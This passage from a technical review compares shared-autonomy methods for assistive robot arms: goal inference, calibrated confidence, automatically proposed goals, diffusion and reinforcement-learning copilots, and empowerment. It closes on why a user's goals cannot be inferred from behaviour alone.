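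This method can handle some consistent errors. If a user always takes a crooked route to the cup, the robot learns to recognize that route, but it also learns to copy it.

Jonnavittula and colleagues calculated a bound on how far the arm could end up from a new goal if the robot had learned only one other goal. If the robot mistakes the new goal for the old one, the bound is its largest permitted share of control times the distance between the two goals. A robot limited to a share of 0.6 could therefore stop up to 30 centimetres short of a new goal half a metre from the old one. If the discriminator works as intended, the bound is much smaller and depends on how similar the goals are. In a one-dimensional example with noisy steering, the bound peaks at 12 centimetres when the goals are 1.4 metres apart and falls to about one centimetre at four metres, because the robot can easily recognize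 a distant goal as new. The bound is also small when the goals are very close, since confusing them causes little error. Simulations agreed closely with the bound when the discriminator kept the robot's share below its limit.

A separate discriminator also worked better than checking whether the imitation network's own predictions agree with one another. In a test with a simulated user lifting a glass, a robot that relied on this check returned control after minor deviations, even though it had seen the task five times, while a robot with the discriminator kept helping. However, when Jonnavittula and colleagues taught the robot up to eight kitchen skills, its assistance got worse as it learned more, partly because different skills passed through similar positions.

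Two user studies had ten participants each. In the first, participants using the new method reached for two known goals with about the same effort as under ordinary goal inference. The studies did not compare the two methods across participants on new tasks, but in one example a user tried to open a drawer when the robot's only known goals were a notepad and a roll of tape. Under ordinary inference, the robot assigned high confidence to the notepad, and the user and robot pulled against each other. With the new method, opening the drawer took significantly less effort after the robot had trained on six repetitions.

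The second study tested the confidence-aware method of Zurek and colleagues on a real arm. Participants dropped a lemon into a pan, poured soup and stirred. The robot knew only some of these tasks at first and could take at most 60% of the control. On the unknown tasks, the confidence-aware robot mistook the new task for a known one and took close to 60% of the control, and participants took significantly longer to finish.

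This contradicts the simulator result, where confidence stayed low on unknown tasks. Jonnavittula and colleagues had to implement this competing method themselves, so the comparison may not show it at its best. The scale of the learned costs could have made the estimates of β too high, or the robot's own motion could have reinforced an early mistake. The tasks were also similar, since all of them involved moving an object to the same pan. The study does not separate these explanations, but any of them would be a practical problem for a robot in a real kitchen.

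### Calibrated intervals

Neither kind of confidence has a guaranteed relation to how often the robot is wrong. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Teleoperation*, try to provide one for systems that translate a two-axis joystick input directly into the movements of seven joints. Their neural network predicts the user's intended movement and a range for each joint. Adaptive conformal prediction, a statistical technique, then adjusts these ranges so that they contain the intended movement a chosen proportion of the time, such as 90%. It widens later ranges after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success. Unusually wide ranges indicate that the robot's prediction of what the user means is uncertain, and the robot can then alert the user or stop.

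The technique makes no assumption about how people steer, so its guarantee does not depend on the noisily rational model. It is a guarantee about the long run, however. With a target miss rate m and an adjustment rate γ, the difference between the actual and the target miss rate after T steps is at most

(max(m, 1 − m) + γ) / (T · γ)

For m = 0.1 and Zhao and colleagues' γ of 0.005, this bound is 181/T. After 181 steps it still allows any miss rate, and it takes 3,620 steps to guarantee a rate within five percentage points of the target. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real sessions are finite. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all steps, so a robot could meet a 10% target while missing on nearly every step of a new task, if that task made up only a tenth of the session.

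The method also needs inputs that the user has labelled with the intended movement, so that the robot can check whether its range contained that movement. These labels would let the robot detect the misjudged stick, which the estimate of β misses. If the user labels an input as straight ahead but the robot predicts a movement at 30 degrees, the prediction is counted as wrong and the ranges widen. But like the method for learning internal dynamics, this requires a calibration session, and the ranges become less reliable the more later use differs from that session.

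Zhao and colleagues tested the approach on a two-dimensional navigation task and on an existing type of assistive arm, which grasped a cup and reached for goals. Without calibration, the network was often too confident when it predicted the wrong movement. Calibration let the robot detect inputs it was likely to misinterpret, but the robot could not tell whether its uncertainty came from people who preferred to do the task differently or from imprecise training examples.

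## Adding goals the robot did not start with

If no known goal explains the user's steering, the robot can hand back control or ask for demonstrations, but it cannot yet help the user reach their goal. Some researchers therefore see the fixed list of goals as the underlying problem. Fu and colleagues argue that the robot should instead infer plausible goals itself and revise them as the scene changes. This has become practical because vision and language models can now recognize objects and suggest what someone might do with them.

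In the running example, adding the missing goal solves the problem. Suppose the robot adds a goal C at 170 degrees, where the user wants to go, and A, B and C start out equally probable. With β = 1, five straight pushes give C a probability of 98.4%. Without C, the same pushes and user model gave A a probability of 99.7%.

### Goals from a camera

The simplest way to build a goal set automatically is to include every object in the robot's view. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a depth camera on the wrist of a robot arm. Software removes the table and background from the camera's three-dimensional picture, then divides the remaining points into clusters, using an object detector's count of the objects as the number of clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a goal. The method works without identifying the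 objects, but it relies on the detector to count them correctly. The researchers still gave the robot a list of places to put objects down.

The robot scores each goal by how closely the user's latest push points toward it (weight 0.3) and how close the hand is to it (weight 0.7). The robot takes more control as the highest score rises, but always leaves the user a share of at least 0.2.

Eighteen people tried this system, direct teleoperation, and a version of the system that used a list of object locations instead of the camera. When the list was complete, people finished significantly faster with the camera than with direct teleoperation, and their times with the camera were within about 10% of their times with the list.

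In another task, the target stood behind two other objects, and the list contained only those two. People did significantly worse with the list-based robot than with no assistance. They rated their frustration with it at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 for direct teleoperation and 2.1 for the camera. One participant thought the robot was stuck in an infinite loop because it kept switching between the two listed objects. Belsare and colleagues say that users could overcome the robot only because it never took full control.

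This result is good evidence that a missing goal can make assistance harmful and adding the goal can remove the harm. But the researchers designed the task to be easy for direct teleoperation and hard for the list-based robot, and the target was an object the camera could find. In a third task, where objects moved and the list went out of date, using the camera did not significantly reduce time or effort.

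### Skills as well as objects

The robot can't tell from an object's location what the user wants to do with it. Casper, a system by Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), infers a skill and an object together, such as pouring into a pot. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text, first lists the combinations that make sense in the scene. It leaves out "place", for example, when the gripper is empty. A second model then uses recent images from the user's steering, with arrows marking the gripper's motion, to pick the most likely combination.

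Casper runs this second step several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. The user accepts or rejects the offer by pressing a key. If they accept, the robot carries out the skill by itself and then returns control. The objects are not limited to a fixed list, but the robot has only eight skills, including picking up, pouring, pushing a door open and pressing a button.

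Thirteen able-bodied people used Casper on a mobile robot for three multi-step tasks, such as choosing a jar of pasta, driving to a table and pouring the pasta into a container. On average, they succeeded in 88.9% of tasks and took 218 seconds, compared with 76.4% and 256 seconds under direct teleoperation. Two older inference methods did worse than no assistance. One, based on the distance to each object, had a success rate of 40.3%, and the other, based on Bayes' rule, had 45.0%. Casper helped both methods choose the skill, so they only had to infer the object.

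The Bayesian method in the user study used only the gripper's distance to each object. On recorded steering, Liu, Shah and colleagues also tested a version that applied the noisily rational model to the user's inputs. The two versions had similar average accuracy, and Casper was more accurate than both. In one recording, the gripper had moved towards a box of sweetener, so the older methods predicted that the user wanted to pour pasta into the box, while Casper predicted the pan.

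Participants complained about wrong intents mainly with the older methods. One said the Bayesian robot's inferred intent was "always wrong" and worried that the robot might accelerate towards them. They mostly complained that Casper was slow or failed to complete a skill after inferring the right one. However, when Fu and colleagues later tested Casper against their own method, users said Casper "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The later study used different tasks and a different robot, and ran Casper on GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o, so it is unclear which of these changes led to the different complaints.

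### A goal set that changes during the task

Fu and colleagues keep the user in control throughout and let the robot revise its set of goals while it helps. They treat goal inference as a particle filter, a method that tracks something hidden with a limited set of guesses, called particles. Here each particle is a goal, such as "open the oven", and its weight is the robot's belief in that goal. The filter reweights the particles after each input and replaces them from time to time. Ordinary goal inference is the special case in which the robot reweights the particles but chooses them only once, at the start.

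A language model proposes the goals. It receives a written description of the scene and a history of the goals the user has completed or rejected, and answers the same request many times independently. The robot groups answers that name the same action and object, then estimates how much of the language model's range of answers it has seen:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once) / (total proposals)

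Coverage is the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next proposal will repeat an earlier one. If two goals have come up only once in 40 proposals, coverage is 95%, and the robot stops collecting proposals. It drops goals that came up only once and gives each of the others an initial belief proportional to how often the model proposed it.

The robot then averages the user's inputs over one second and updates its belief with the same cosine rule as in the running example. It compares the averaged input with the action it would take for each goal. That action need not point straight at the object. To open an oven, for instance, the robot lines up the gripper with the door and then pulls.

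With belief capped at 0.95, the robot assists once its belief in the leading goal passes 0.8, and even then its share of control is only 0.1. If the cosine is negative for every goal, the robot gives no help, and the language model uses this in its next proposals. The language model also writes the code for new skills and revises it using recordings of how the user steered.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, had already used a similar method to model how people infer goals. Their participants guessed which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. The model proposed likely words and then tested them with Bayesian inference. It predicted people's guesses better than exact inference over hundreds of words did, and it reproduced their "garden-path" errors, in which misleading early cues suggest the wrong goals. A robot that infers goals from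 proposals could make the same kind of error.

### A study with 12 participants

Fu and colleagues had 12 people use a joystick to control a robot arm in three scenes, each with several objects and possible tasks. They compared their method with direct teleoperation, Casper and SAPS (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which blends the user's commands with those of a pretrained robot model. For the first two scenes, they gave Casper and their method a library of suitable skills and trained SAPS on demonstrations of the tasks. They did not prepare any of the systems this way for the third scene.

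In the prepared scenes, people succeeded more often and finished sooner with the new method than with Casper or SAPS. It also inferred the goal more accurately than Casper. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it, and the remaining one preferred direct teleoperation.

The new method had similar success rates and completion times to direct teleoperation, but users spent less of that time operating the joystick or pressing buttons. This could matter a great deal to someone who finds steering tiring, though the participants came from a university campus and had an average age of 22. The tasks may have taken just as long partly because the robot has only a small share of control. If the user lets go of the joystick, the arm moves at a tenth of the speed the robot's skill commands.

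In the unprepared scene, participants steered the whole task themselves the first time, and the robot used the recording to write a skill. By the third attempt, all of them succeeded, compared with about 67% with SAPS. However, participants repeated these tasks only with the new method, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The study does not show how much the changing goal set contributed, because Casper also differs from the new method in handing the whole skill to the robot. No condition combined the new method's small share of control with a fixed list of goals. Printed markers identified the objects, to keep recognition errors from affecting the comparison. In a home, a robot that fails to recognize an object cannot propose it as a goal.

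### Predictions from recorded steering

*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026), one of two other projects that tested goal inference on recordings, calls its method goal-free because nobody specifies the goals in advance. The robot still builds a list of candidate goals by looking for objects, or parts of objects, that stand out in the camera image and that its gripper could grasp. It then updates their probabilities as the arm moves.

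One person steered an arm without assistance to make tea, fetch medicine and pack belongings, and the method was then run on recordings of these tasks. The correct target was among the candidates in all 20 steps. On average, the robot's leading guess became correct after 3.7 seconds, which was 49.6 seconds before the person first tried to grasp the object. From then on, it was correct 96.4% of the time.

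These figures suggest that a robot could know the goal early enough to help, but the researchers determined when the guess became correct by comparing it with the true target, which a robot in use would not know. The person was also slow, partly because they could see the arm only through cameras. Before each step, they held the arm still for ten seconds while the robot analysed the scene. The robot took 4.9 seconds on average to find the candidates and did not revise them until the next step.

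In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer the user's goal without a list of candidates. Their model takes four moments from the recent steering and a list of completed actions as input. It generates a short description of the current action and another of the goal it serves, which they call the mission. For example, picking up an apple could serve the mission of putting it on a plate or in a basket. They trained the model on 5,500 robot recordings labeled with both the action and the mission.

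Each description's score measures how similar its meaning is to that of the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. On new recordings, the model averaged 0.825 for actions and 0.821 for missions, while the best of six other models reached 0.581 and 0.564. When neither label had appeared in training, the model's scores fell to 0.726 and 0.717. In a stricter test, the correct label was among the ten closest to the model's description 76.6% of the time for actions and 78.8% for missions, but a robot that has to act needs the correct label to rank first.

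The model achieves much of this accuracy without using the user's steering. It still scored 0.793 for actions and 0.792 for missions when given only the first images of an action, before any of its motion. It seems to rely mainly on what people usually do next in a similar scene. That should help a user with an ordinary goal, but there is little reason to expect good predictions for someone with an unusual one.

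Jia and colleagues also tested the model on a real arm in five tasks, running each method five times per task. Once the user approved the predicted mission, a second model completed it. Users spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o made the predictions, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. The second model had trained on at least 100 demonstrations of each task, so the robot could describe far more missions than it could carry out. The second model also moved the arm more slowly than a skilled user did, so tasks did not always finish sooner when users steered less. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not provide calibrated confidence and that it is still hard to know when to trust its predictions.

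### Goals that nobody proposes

Automatic proposals make a missing goal less likely but do not rule it out. In the particle filter, 95% coverage describes what the language model would propose next, not what the user wants. If the model proposes "clean the plate" all 20 times, coverage is 100%, even if the user wants to put the sponge in the microwave. Unless the designer sets a minimum number of proposals, the robot could stop after two, because two matching proposals already give 100% coverage.

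Dropping goals that the language model proposed only once removes the unusual ones, although keeping them with a low initial belief would do little harm. Suppose the model proposed A 20 times and C twice. A user who pushes straight at C then needs five pushes, instead of two, to raise the robot's belief in C to 80% against A. If C is missing from the robot's set of goals, the robot cannot infer it however many times the user pushes.

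The rule against helping when every cosine is negative detects only some missing goals. With A and B as the only listed goals, a push at 170 degrees has a cosine of 0.17 with A, so the rule does not apply. After two pushes, A has a probability of 91% and the robot starts helping the user move toward A. The robot's small share of control limits the effect of this mistake, so when the user pushes at 170 degrees, the arm moves at 164.

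In this layout, the rule applies only to pushes between 180 and 270 degrees, a quarter of all directions. As with the estimate of β, a longer list of goals makes a missing goal harder to detect, and with three goals evenly spaced around the circle, the rule never applies. On a real table, the goals may all lie on one side of the arm, and the rule would still apply when the user pulls the arm away from them.

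Asking the user to approve each prediction, as both Casper and the system from Jia and colleagues do, is a more reliable check. It prevents the robot from carrying out the wrong skill, but a user whose goal is missing may have to reject one offer after another. Casper also requires several answers to agree, which reduces bad offers when the scene is ambiguous. This gives less protection against a mistaken assumption about what people normally do, because all the answers come from the same model and may share that assumption.

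### More goals to confuse

A longer list also makes listed goals harder to tell apart. With goals 90 degrees apart and β = 1, two pushes straight toward A give it more than 80% of the probability. If the other goal is only 20 degrees from A, each push adds 0.06 to the log-odds, and the user needs 23 pushes to pass 80%. The directions to the two goals usually separate as the arm gets closer, but by then there is less of the movement left to help with.

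Kenny and colleagues saw this problem with tea bags that were only two to three centimetres high, lay close together and looked alike. In one trial, the robot guessed correctly before the person moved, but its guess was correct only 67.4% of the time during the rest of the approach.

Two goals can also involve the same object. When the robot in Fu and colleagues' system has no skill for a goal, it assumes that the user will move straight towards the object. If it has no skill for either picking up or pushing a sponge, every input fits both goals equally well, and their relative probabilities stay as the language model's proposals set them. If the model proposed picking up far more often than pushing, and both passed the cut-off, the robot could strongly favour picking up without any evidence from the user.

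Telling users what the robot has inferred can reduce this confusion. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people used the earlier camera-based system with and without a display or a spoken message. With either kind of feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the user's significantly more of the time and changed significantly less often. The inference method did not change, so the improvement came from how people steered when they could see or hear the robot's guess.

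Showing every candidate with its probability did not improve the match significantly more than drawing a box around the leading one. In a simple shelving task, 52% of participants liked the full display best, but only 16% did in a sorting task with six objects on a crowded table. Users could see from a full display that their goal is missing, but the display becomes harder to read as the list grows. The researchers did not test this use, because they had trained the object detector on the objects in the tasks.

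### The same assumptions about steering

Adding goals does not correct the user model. The particle filter scores inputs with the noisily rational model, so when the user wants A but misjudges the stick by 60 degrees, the input still counts as evidence for B. A longer list of goals makes such errors more harmful. With a goal every 20 degrees, an error of just over 10 degrees is enough to make another goal fit better, compared with 45 degrees when A and B are the only goals.

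Casper and the model by Jia and colleagues infer the goal from images of where the arm has gone, rather than with this formula. If the user misjudges the controls, those images show the arm heading for the wrong object. Common sense can sometimes make up for this. If the robot is holding an open jar of pasta, a pot is a more likely goal than a laptop, even if the user is accidentally steering towards the laptop. If the choice is between two pots, however, both goals are equally plausible, and the robot can use only the misleading motion to choose between them.

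## Assisting without inferring a goal

Inferring the wrong goal harms the user because the robot moves the arm towards it. Some researchers therefore want the robot to correct the user's actions without inferring a goal. A clumsy or unsafe input often needs the same correction whatever the user wants, and the user can supply the direction. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) write that a fixed list of goals may be reasonable when a few graspable objects sit on a table, but not when there are very many potential goals or they are poorly defined.

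A robot that executes the effect the user expected also needs no goal set, but it must first learn the user's beliefs in a calibration session. Alternatively, the robot can learn what good control looks like from rewards or demonstrations, or try to keep as many options as possible open for the user.

### The acceptable action closest to the user's

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) train assisting software, which they call a copilot, by trial and error. Its neural network receives the machine's state and the user's latest input, and estimates Q(a), the total reward that would follow each possible action a. Part of the reward is general, such as a penalty for tilting, and the rest comes from the user, who signals success or failure at the end. Because the user's inputs depend on their goal, the network can learn to respond to the goal without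 a list of goals or a user model.

Always executing the best action would often override the user, who would then find it hard to steer. The copilot instead picks the action most similar to the user's input from those that satisfy

Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − τ) · (Q_max − Q_min)

Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest values of any action in that state. The tolerance τ (α in the paper) runs from 0, where only the best action qualifies, to 1, where every action qualifies and the user has direct control.

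Twelve people played Lunar Lander with τ = 0.6. All of them landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often than without the copilot. They also landed more often than the copilot alone, but crashed more often than it did. The copilot landed less often on its own because it could not observe the landing site. Participants found it somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in stabilizing the lander.

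Four people then flew a real quadrotor, which had to land on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the user wanted to see. Assistance greatly increased success, but τ was 1 whenever the user pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the copilot flew only when the user was not pressing a key and never corrected an input. The result supports dividing a task between user and robot more than correcting the user's actions.

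In simulations where a goal set and a user model were both available and roughly right, a copilot that received an inferred goal did better than one that received only raw inputs. The copilot's performance also depended on which users it had trained with. One type of simulated user pointed towards the landing site with the side thrusters and never fired the main engine. This user landed 46% of the time with a copilot trained on the same type, but 0% and 10% of the time with copilots trained on slow or error-prone users. These tests did not cover unfamiliar tasks, because every game required the same kind of landing.

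This training usually needs more games than human participants can play, so researchers often train copilots with simulated users. Yoneda and colleagues warn that a copilot trained with an unrealistic simulated user may not work with real people. According to Zhou and colleagues, the more recent *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) still trains its copilot with a simulated person, in a digital copy of the real setting. The copilot is residual, meaning that it adds a correction to the user's command.

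### Moving an action towards expert behaviour

Yoneda and colleagues avoid both rewards and simulated users in training. They use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples. The examples are expert actions, with all information about the expert's goal deleted. To assist, the copilot first adds noise to the user's action:

noised action = √s · (user's action) + √(1 − s) · noise

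The number s falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases. The network then removes the noise, which produces an action more like an expert's. A little noise keeps the result close to what the user did, but too much erases the user's action, and the copilot does what some expert would have done for the expert's own goal. In a simulation with two goals, too much noise split the paths evenly between them, although the user always wanted the left one.

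Seventeen people played Lunar Lander and a variant in which they had to reach a point above the ground. With the copilot, success rose from 2% to 32% in the first game and from 17% to 35% in the second. Much of this gain may come from the copilot's general flying skill, since with its help a simulated user who gave no input succeeded in 27% of landings and 20% of reaching games. In another test, 14 people used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts. Success rose from 89% to 100%, and the task took about a third less time.

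*FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the method with a related kind of model that, according to Zhou and colleagues, makes this sort of assistance practical in real time. *DiSCo* (Diffusion Sequence Copilots, 2026) blends the user's recent inputs with patterns learned from expert demonstrations. It plans sequences of actions that are consistent with what the user has done so far, whereas the original copilot corrects one action at a time.

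### The demonstrations act as a goal set

The copilot has no list of goals, but it learned from demonstrations that reached particular goals. Yoneda and colleagues explicitly assume that whatever the user wants to achieve occurs in those demonstrations.

Suppose the experts in the running example only ever moved straight to A or straight to B, equally often. The user pushes at 170 degrees, towards a goal that no expert visited. An ideal denoiser returns one of the two expert actions, and favours the one more likely to have produced the noised action. On average over the noise, the log-odds of A against B are

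(s / (1 − s)) · (cos(angle to A) − cos(angle to B))

This is the update for one push under the noisily rational model, with β = s / (1 − s). At s = 0.5, β is 1. With noise included, the copilot responds to the push by moving the arm towards A about 70% of the time and towards B about 30% of the time. On average, the arm moves slightly away from the user's goal. When a user pushes straight at A, the copilot moves the arm towards A only 68% of the time, so it again moves towards A more often for the user who does not want A.

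The user's steering errors also carry over into the assistance. If the user wants A but misjudges the stick, so that the arm would move at 30 degrees, the nearest expert action is the one towards B.

A real network that adds little noise changes the user's action less, so it does less harm and gives less help. The copilot also treats each push separately, so earlier pushes do not reinforce its error as they do with a belief. A copilot with memory, like the one in *DiSCo*, should distinguish A from B more reliably, but more history cannot reveal a goal that is absent from the demonstrations.

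Yoneda and colleagues did not test a goal that was missing from the demonstrations. In their block-pushing task, for instance, the demonstrations covered both target zones. Even there, the copilot slightly hindered a simulated expert, whose success rate fell from 99% to 95%. Fu and colleagues say this whole family of methods may struggle with tasks or behaviours outside the training data.

### Intervening only when every goal would benefit

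In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) keep the diffusion copilot but restrict when it can act. They first train an expert policy that is given the goal, then use it to estimate the value of any action for any goal. While the user steers, the robot compares the copilot's action with the user's and executes the copilot's only if it is better for every goal in an assumed goal space. In Lunar Lander, for example, a move that would flip the craft is bad wherever the user wants to land.

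In the misjudged-stick version of the running example, this rule prevents the harm. The user's movement at 30 degrees is better for B than a movement towards A would be, and better for A than a movement towards B. The copilot therefore never intervenes, which also means it does not correct the user's error. A longer list of goals makes this rule more cautious, whereas in goal inference it makes goals easier to confuse.

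The copilot takes over from the user who wants to go to 170 degrees every time it proposes moving towards A, because that movement is better for both A and B than the user's push. If the goal space included 170 degrees, the user would keep control.

McMahan and colleagues argue that their method can generalize to goals not seen in training. This is plausible for corrections that help almost everyone, such as levelling a tilting craft, but less so for a robot arm at a table, where a movement that is a mistake for one user may be what another wants. They also prove that the assistance does not make a nearly optimal user worse, and that a very unskilled user with assistance does at least as well as the copilot alone. Both guarantees assume that the user's goal is in the goal space, and neither covers users between these extremes.

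In simulations, the method did better than either no assistance or a copilot that was always active. Eight people also controlled the lander better with it, reported more autonomy and preferred it to both alternatives.

### Blending with a pretrained policy

If the training data act as a goal set, one response is to train on far more data. SAPS, the June 2026 system by Zhou and colleagues, combines the user's commands with those of π0.5, a vision-language-action model pretrained on many robot tasks. The model also receives a written instruction, so it does not need to infer the task from the user's steering.

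When the user lets go, the model drives alone. When the user moves the joystick, one of three rules applies. Takeover gives the user full control, and equal blending gives them half. The third rule depends on θ, the angle between the user's command and the model's:

user's share = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−6 · cos θ))

The user's share is almost 0 when the two commands agree, 0.5 when they are at right angles and almost 1 when they are opposed. If the model's command points toward A and the user pushes at 170 degrees, the two commands are 80 degrees apart, so the user's share is only 0.26 and the arm moves at 108 degrees. If the user exaggerates and pushes at 190 degrees, the arm moves at 170 degrees, at 74% of full speed. Under equal blending, the arm could move in that direction only much more slowly.

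Fourteen able-bodied people tried the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The table shows each method's success rate.

| Method | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Direct teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Share based on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

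Equal blending probably did poorly in simulation because one task required the user to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model. Takeover had the highest success rate on the real arm even though, like the quadrotor copilot, it never corrects the user's actions. It succeeds by letting the user and the model take turns, though each often fails alone.

SAPS also provides the most direct evidence about unfamiliar situations. In one simulated test, Zhou and colleagues moved an object away from its position in the training data. When they moved it 15 centimetres or more, the model alone succeeded 22.9% of the time, while expert users working with it succeeded more than 93% of the time. In another test, they swapped objects or changed the task. The model alone succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with between 92.6% and 97.4% when an expert user worked with it. Direct teleoperation succeeded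 slightly more often, at 98.8%, but took more than three times as long.

The model can therefore be useful outside its training data if the user can override it. But those results come from experts, and the participants in Fu and colleagues' study succeeded less often with SAPS in the unprepared scene. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that SAPS can fail when the model is confidently wrong, and that blending can steer an object into an obstacle if the user's commands and the model's actions lead to opposite sides of it.

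They also tested SAPS with a man with quadriplegia who had extensive experience with robots. He finished faster with SAPS, and on the real arm he succeeded equally often with and without it. But he preferred direct teleoperation, and found it less work on the real arm.

### Keeping the user's options open

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, do not train the robot to imitate good actions for particular tasks. Their robot tries to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much the user's actions can affect what happens next:

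E(x) = max I(actions; final state | x)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the user's next few actions reveal about the state they lead to. The maximum is over all ways of choosing those actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the user can reach. On a large open grid, someone in the middle can reach 13 squares within two moves and has an empowerment of 2.56, while someone in a corner can reach only six and has an empowerment of 1.79.

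In simulations, heavy blocks trapped a person on a grid, and a robot could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. When the person started in the centre, a robot that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded if the true goal was one of them, but only 55% of the time if it was not. A robot that treated every square as a possible goal succeeded 50% of the time. The robot sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited next to it, which gave the robot no further evidence. A robot that maximized empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the robot inferred the goal from a pair that included the true goal. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the goal set is small and correct.

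They also had 20 people play Lunar Lander with two copilots trained by reinforcement learning. One received an extra reward for keeping the lander in states from which random actions led to widely varying positions, a proxy for empowerment that is quick to compute. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with the other, a significant difference. However, both copilots were also rewarded for landing at the right site, so the study shows that empowerment is useful when added to a task reward but doesn't test whether it can replace one.

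Empowerment can work against a user who wants one particular outcome. Landing ends the game and leaves no further options, so when Du and colleagues weighted empowerment too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Assistive arms would face the same conflict in many ordinary tasks. Pouring a drink or cutting food rules out other options, and reaching for something at the edge of the table leaves the arm fewer places to move. A robot that only maximized empowerment would tend to resist all of these actions, even if the user's steering made the goal obvious.

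The measure also depends on whose options are counted. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one person can reduce a bystander's empowerment. In its illustration, the bystander's actions lead to different futures without the assistant, but all lead to the same future once the assistant acts. In a home, the bystander could be a relative or carer who uses the same kitchen.

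## Whether the robot can tell which assumption failed

The right remedy for a wrong user model depends on its cause. If the user's goal is missing from the robot's list of goals, the robot should learn it. If the user misunderstands the controls, the robot should translate their inputs. If the user knows what to do but steers clumsily, the robot should help more. To choose between these remedies, the robot therefore needs to be able to tell the causes apart.

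Suppose the arm in the running example moves steadily at 30 degrees. The user may want A and misjudge the stick by 60 degrees, or want an unlisted goal at 30 degrees and steer perfectly, or want B and always push 30 degrees to the left of it. The robot observes the same pushes in all three cases. The table shows how far the arm's direction would be from the user's goal under three responses.

| What the user wants and does | Robot turns every push 60° to the left | Robot leaves the user in control | Robot drives to B |
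|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A, misjudges the stick by 60° | 0° | 60° | 90° |
| Wants an unlisted goal at 30°, steers perfectly | 60° | 0° | 30° |
| Wants B, always pushes 30° to the left of it | 90° | 30° | 0° |

Each response is exactly right for one user and at least 30 degrees off for the other two. The robot cannot use its confidence to choose among them, because that confidence depends only on the pushes and the listed goals, so the estimated β for goal B is 4.1 in every row.

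### A clumsy user or a new goal

Random errors can produce the same estimate. A user who aims at B but scatters their pushes on both sides of it also gets a β of 4.1 if the cosine of the error averages 0.87, the cosine of 30 degrees. The robot can distinguish the two cases by checking which side of B each push falls on. A constant error always falls on the same side, while randomly scattered pushes all fall on one side only one time in 16 for five pushes and one time in 512 for ten. The robot has to count separate movements, however, not joystick samples.

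Low confidence is harder to interpret. The estimated β for goal A is 0.35 both for the user who pushes straight at the unlisted goal at 170 degrees and for a user who wants A but controls the stick so poorly that their pushes scatter almost evenly around the circle. Zurek and colleagues' rule gives both users full control, which suits the first but leaves the second without help. Their robot may then ask the second user to demonstrate the supposedly new task, and learn a goal from steering that is mostly noise. A robot that takes more control whenever the user struggles would help the second user but work against the first.

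The robot can tell these two users apart by ignoring its list of goals and averaging the pushes as vectors. The average vector is as long as a single push for the user heading to 170 degrees, but for the noisy user it shrinks towards 17% of that length as pushes accumulate. Because of chance, the noisy user's average is typically still about 47% of full length after five pushes and about 22% after 50. A long average vector does not prove that a goal is missing from the list, since a user who misjudges the stick also produces one.

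The noise in a user's input may also change during a session. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, fatigue complicates inference for people who control a robot through electrical signals from their muscles or brain. If the robot's confidence drops late in the day, the user could be tired or could have started something new.

Researchers who study physical corrections to a robot arm have interpreted low confidence in two ways. Some methods attribute it to noisy or suboptimal human actions, while another assumes that the robot lacks a feature (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023, *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) takes the second approach, in which the robot starts learning a new feature whenever the estimated β falls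 below a threshold.

Lourenço and colleagues add another possible cause, that the robot has the right feature but learned it badly. If a vase always stood on the laptop during training, the robot cannot tell which of the two to avoid once someone separates them. A robot that treats every such failure as a missing feature keeps adding features it does not need. Their method, tested on a simulated arm, tries to identify which objects an existing feature depends on before asking the person to teach a new one. But it treats low confidence as a sign of faulty features, so it does not test whether the person is steering badly.

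### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

The ambiguity is much more general than these examples. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which captures what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all their biases. The person's policy, π = p(R), specifies what they do in every situation. An observer sees only π and must infer p and R from it.

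Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the human's policy π perfectly, so further observation cannot help. They show that for any reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

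An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But several absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π:

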